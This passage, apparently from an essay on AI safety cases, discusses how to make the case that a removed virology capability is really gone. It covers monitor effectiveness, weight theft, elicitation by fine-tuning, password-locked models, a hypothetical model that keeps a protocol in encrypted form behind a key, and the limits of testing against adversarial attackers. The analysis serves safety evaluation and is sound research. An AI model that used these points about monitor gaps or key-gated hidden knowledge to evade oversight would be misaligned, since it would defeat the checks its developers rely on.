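With a monitored service, the developer can combine arguments from inability and control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection that reduce the company's dependence on any single safeguard, with monitoring of frontier models in most internal and external deployments. If 3% of hazardous attempts would succeed with the ablated model, and a monitor stops 90% of those, then 0.3% of attempts get through. This assumes the monitor works as well against skilled attackers as against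 clumsy ones, which it probably doesn't. Still, the developer can suspend accounts, and can withdraw the model if a defeater turns up.

The service has a weakness that a published ablated model doesn't have, because the intact model remains on the developer's servers. Westover warns that approving deployments one by one ignores other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research by people who would use it for harm. Theft of the complete weights would be a similar danger here, because the thief would get the virology module. Testing the ablated model doesn't measure how well the developer guards the complete weights, so their security needs a separate safety case.

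### Can tests show that a capability is absent?

Supporters of gradient routing argue that developers can check removal before deployment by trying hard to bring the capability back, especially by fine-tuning. Testers can't try every prompt. But suppose that whenever some prompt would make the model produce something hazardous, a small change to the weights would make it do so on prompts that the testers can try. If $f(x,\theta)$ is the output for prompt $x$ with weights $\theta$, $H$ the set of hazardous outputs and $X_0$ the set of prompts available to the testers, the assumption is

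$$\exists x:\ f(x,\theta)\in H\ \Rightarrow\ \exists x'\in X_0,\ \theta':\ f(x',\theta')\in H\ \text{ and }\ d(\theta,\theta')<\varepsilon$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights. If this is true and no small change to the weights produces a hazardous output on the available prompts, then no dangerous prompt exists.

The experiments with password-locked models support the assumption, since a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover a skill that only a password had unlocked. But it isn't true of every network. A model could store a dangerous protocol in encrypted form and print it only when the prompt contains the key. Fine-tuning without the key would not recover the protocol. Nothing in ordinary training rewards encrypting knowledge that leaks into the core, so this is more of a worry if someone has tampered with the training than if knowledge has leaked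 by accident. The DETER models are a more ordinary problem, because they resisted fine-tuning far more than a filtered model did and probably didn't store correspondingly less knowledge.

Comparison with a baseline shows how much of any recovered capability is new learning. A harder problem is that testers can't try every small change to the weights, just as they can't try every prompt, although fine-tuning is a much more efficient search than guessing prompts.

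In *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough*, an opinion piece for business readers, Somani (2026) argues that an AI system has infinitely many possible inputs, so even a huge set of tests covers almost none of them. Tests show what happened in the cases someone tried, but they can't establish what is impossible. He recommends formal methods, which prove exact statements about a system within a defined boundary.

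No finite set of tests can prove that a hazardous capability is absent, mainly because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If 300 random attempts all fail, we can be about 95% confident that the average success rate is below 1%, however many possible inputs there are. But attackers look for the rare inputs that work, and a model with an average success rate of one in a million can still have a prompt that works every time.

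Formal methods can't yet prove that deleting a module has removed a hazardous capability. A program can prove that the module's weights are zero, but proving that the remaining weights can't provide "useful help with making a virus" would require an exact definition of that phrase, which nobody has. Somani himself says that formal methods can't prove that a system will never do anything bad.

A safety case need not prove that the hazardous capability is absent if its claims name an attacker, a budget, a baseline and a threshold. Tests can refute such claims, and a claim gains support each time a serious attempt to refute it fails. How much support it gains depends on how good the attempt was, so the case should record which methods the testers used and when. If a later method elicits clearly more of the capability from the ablated model than from the baseline, the developer has to reopen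 the case, however many earlier tests the model passed.
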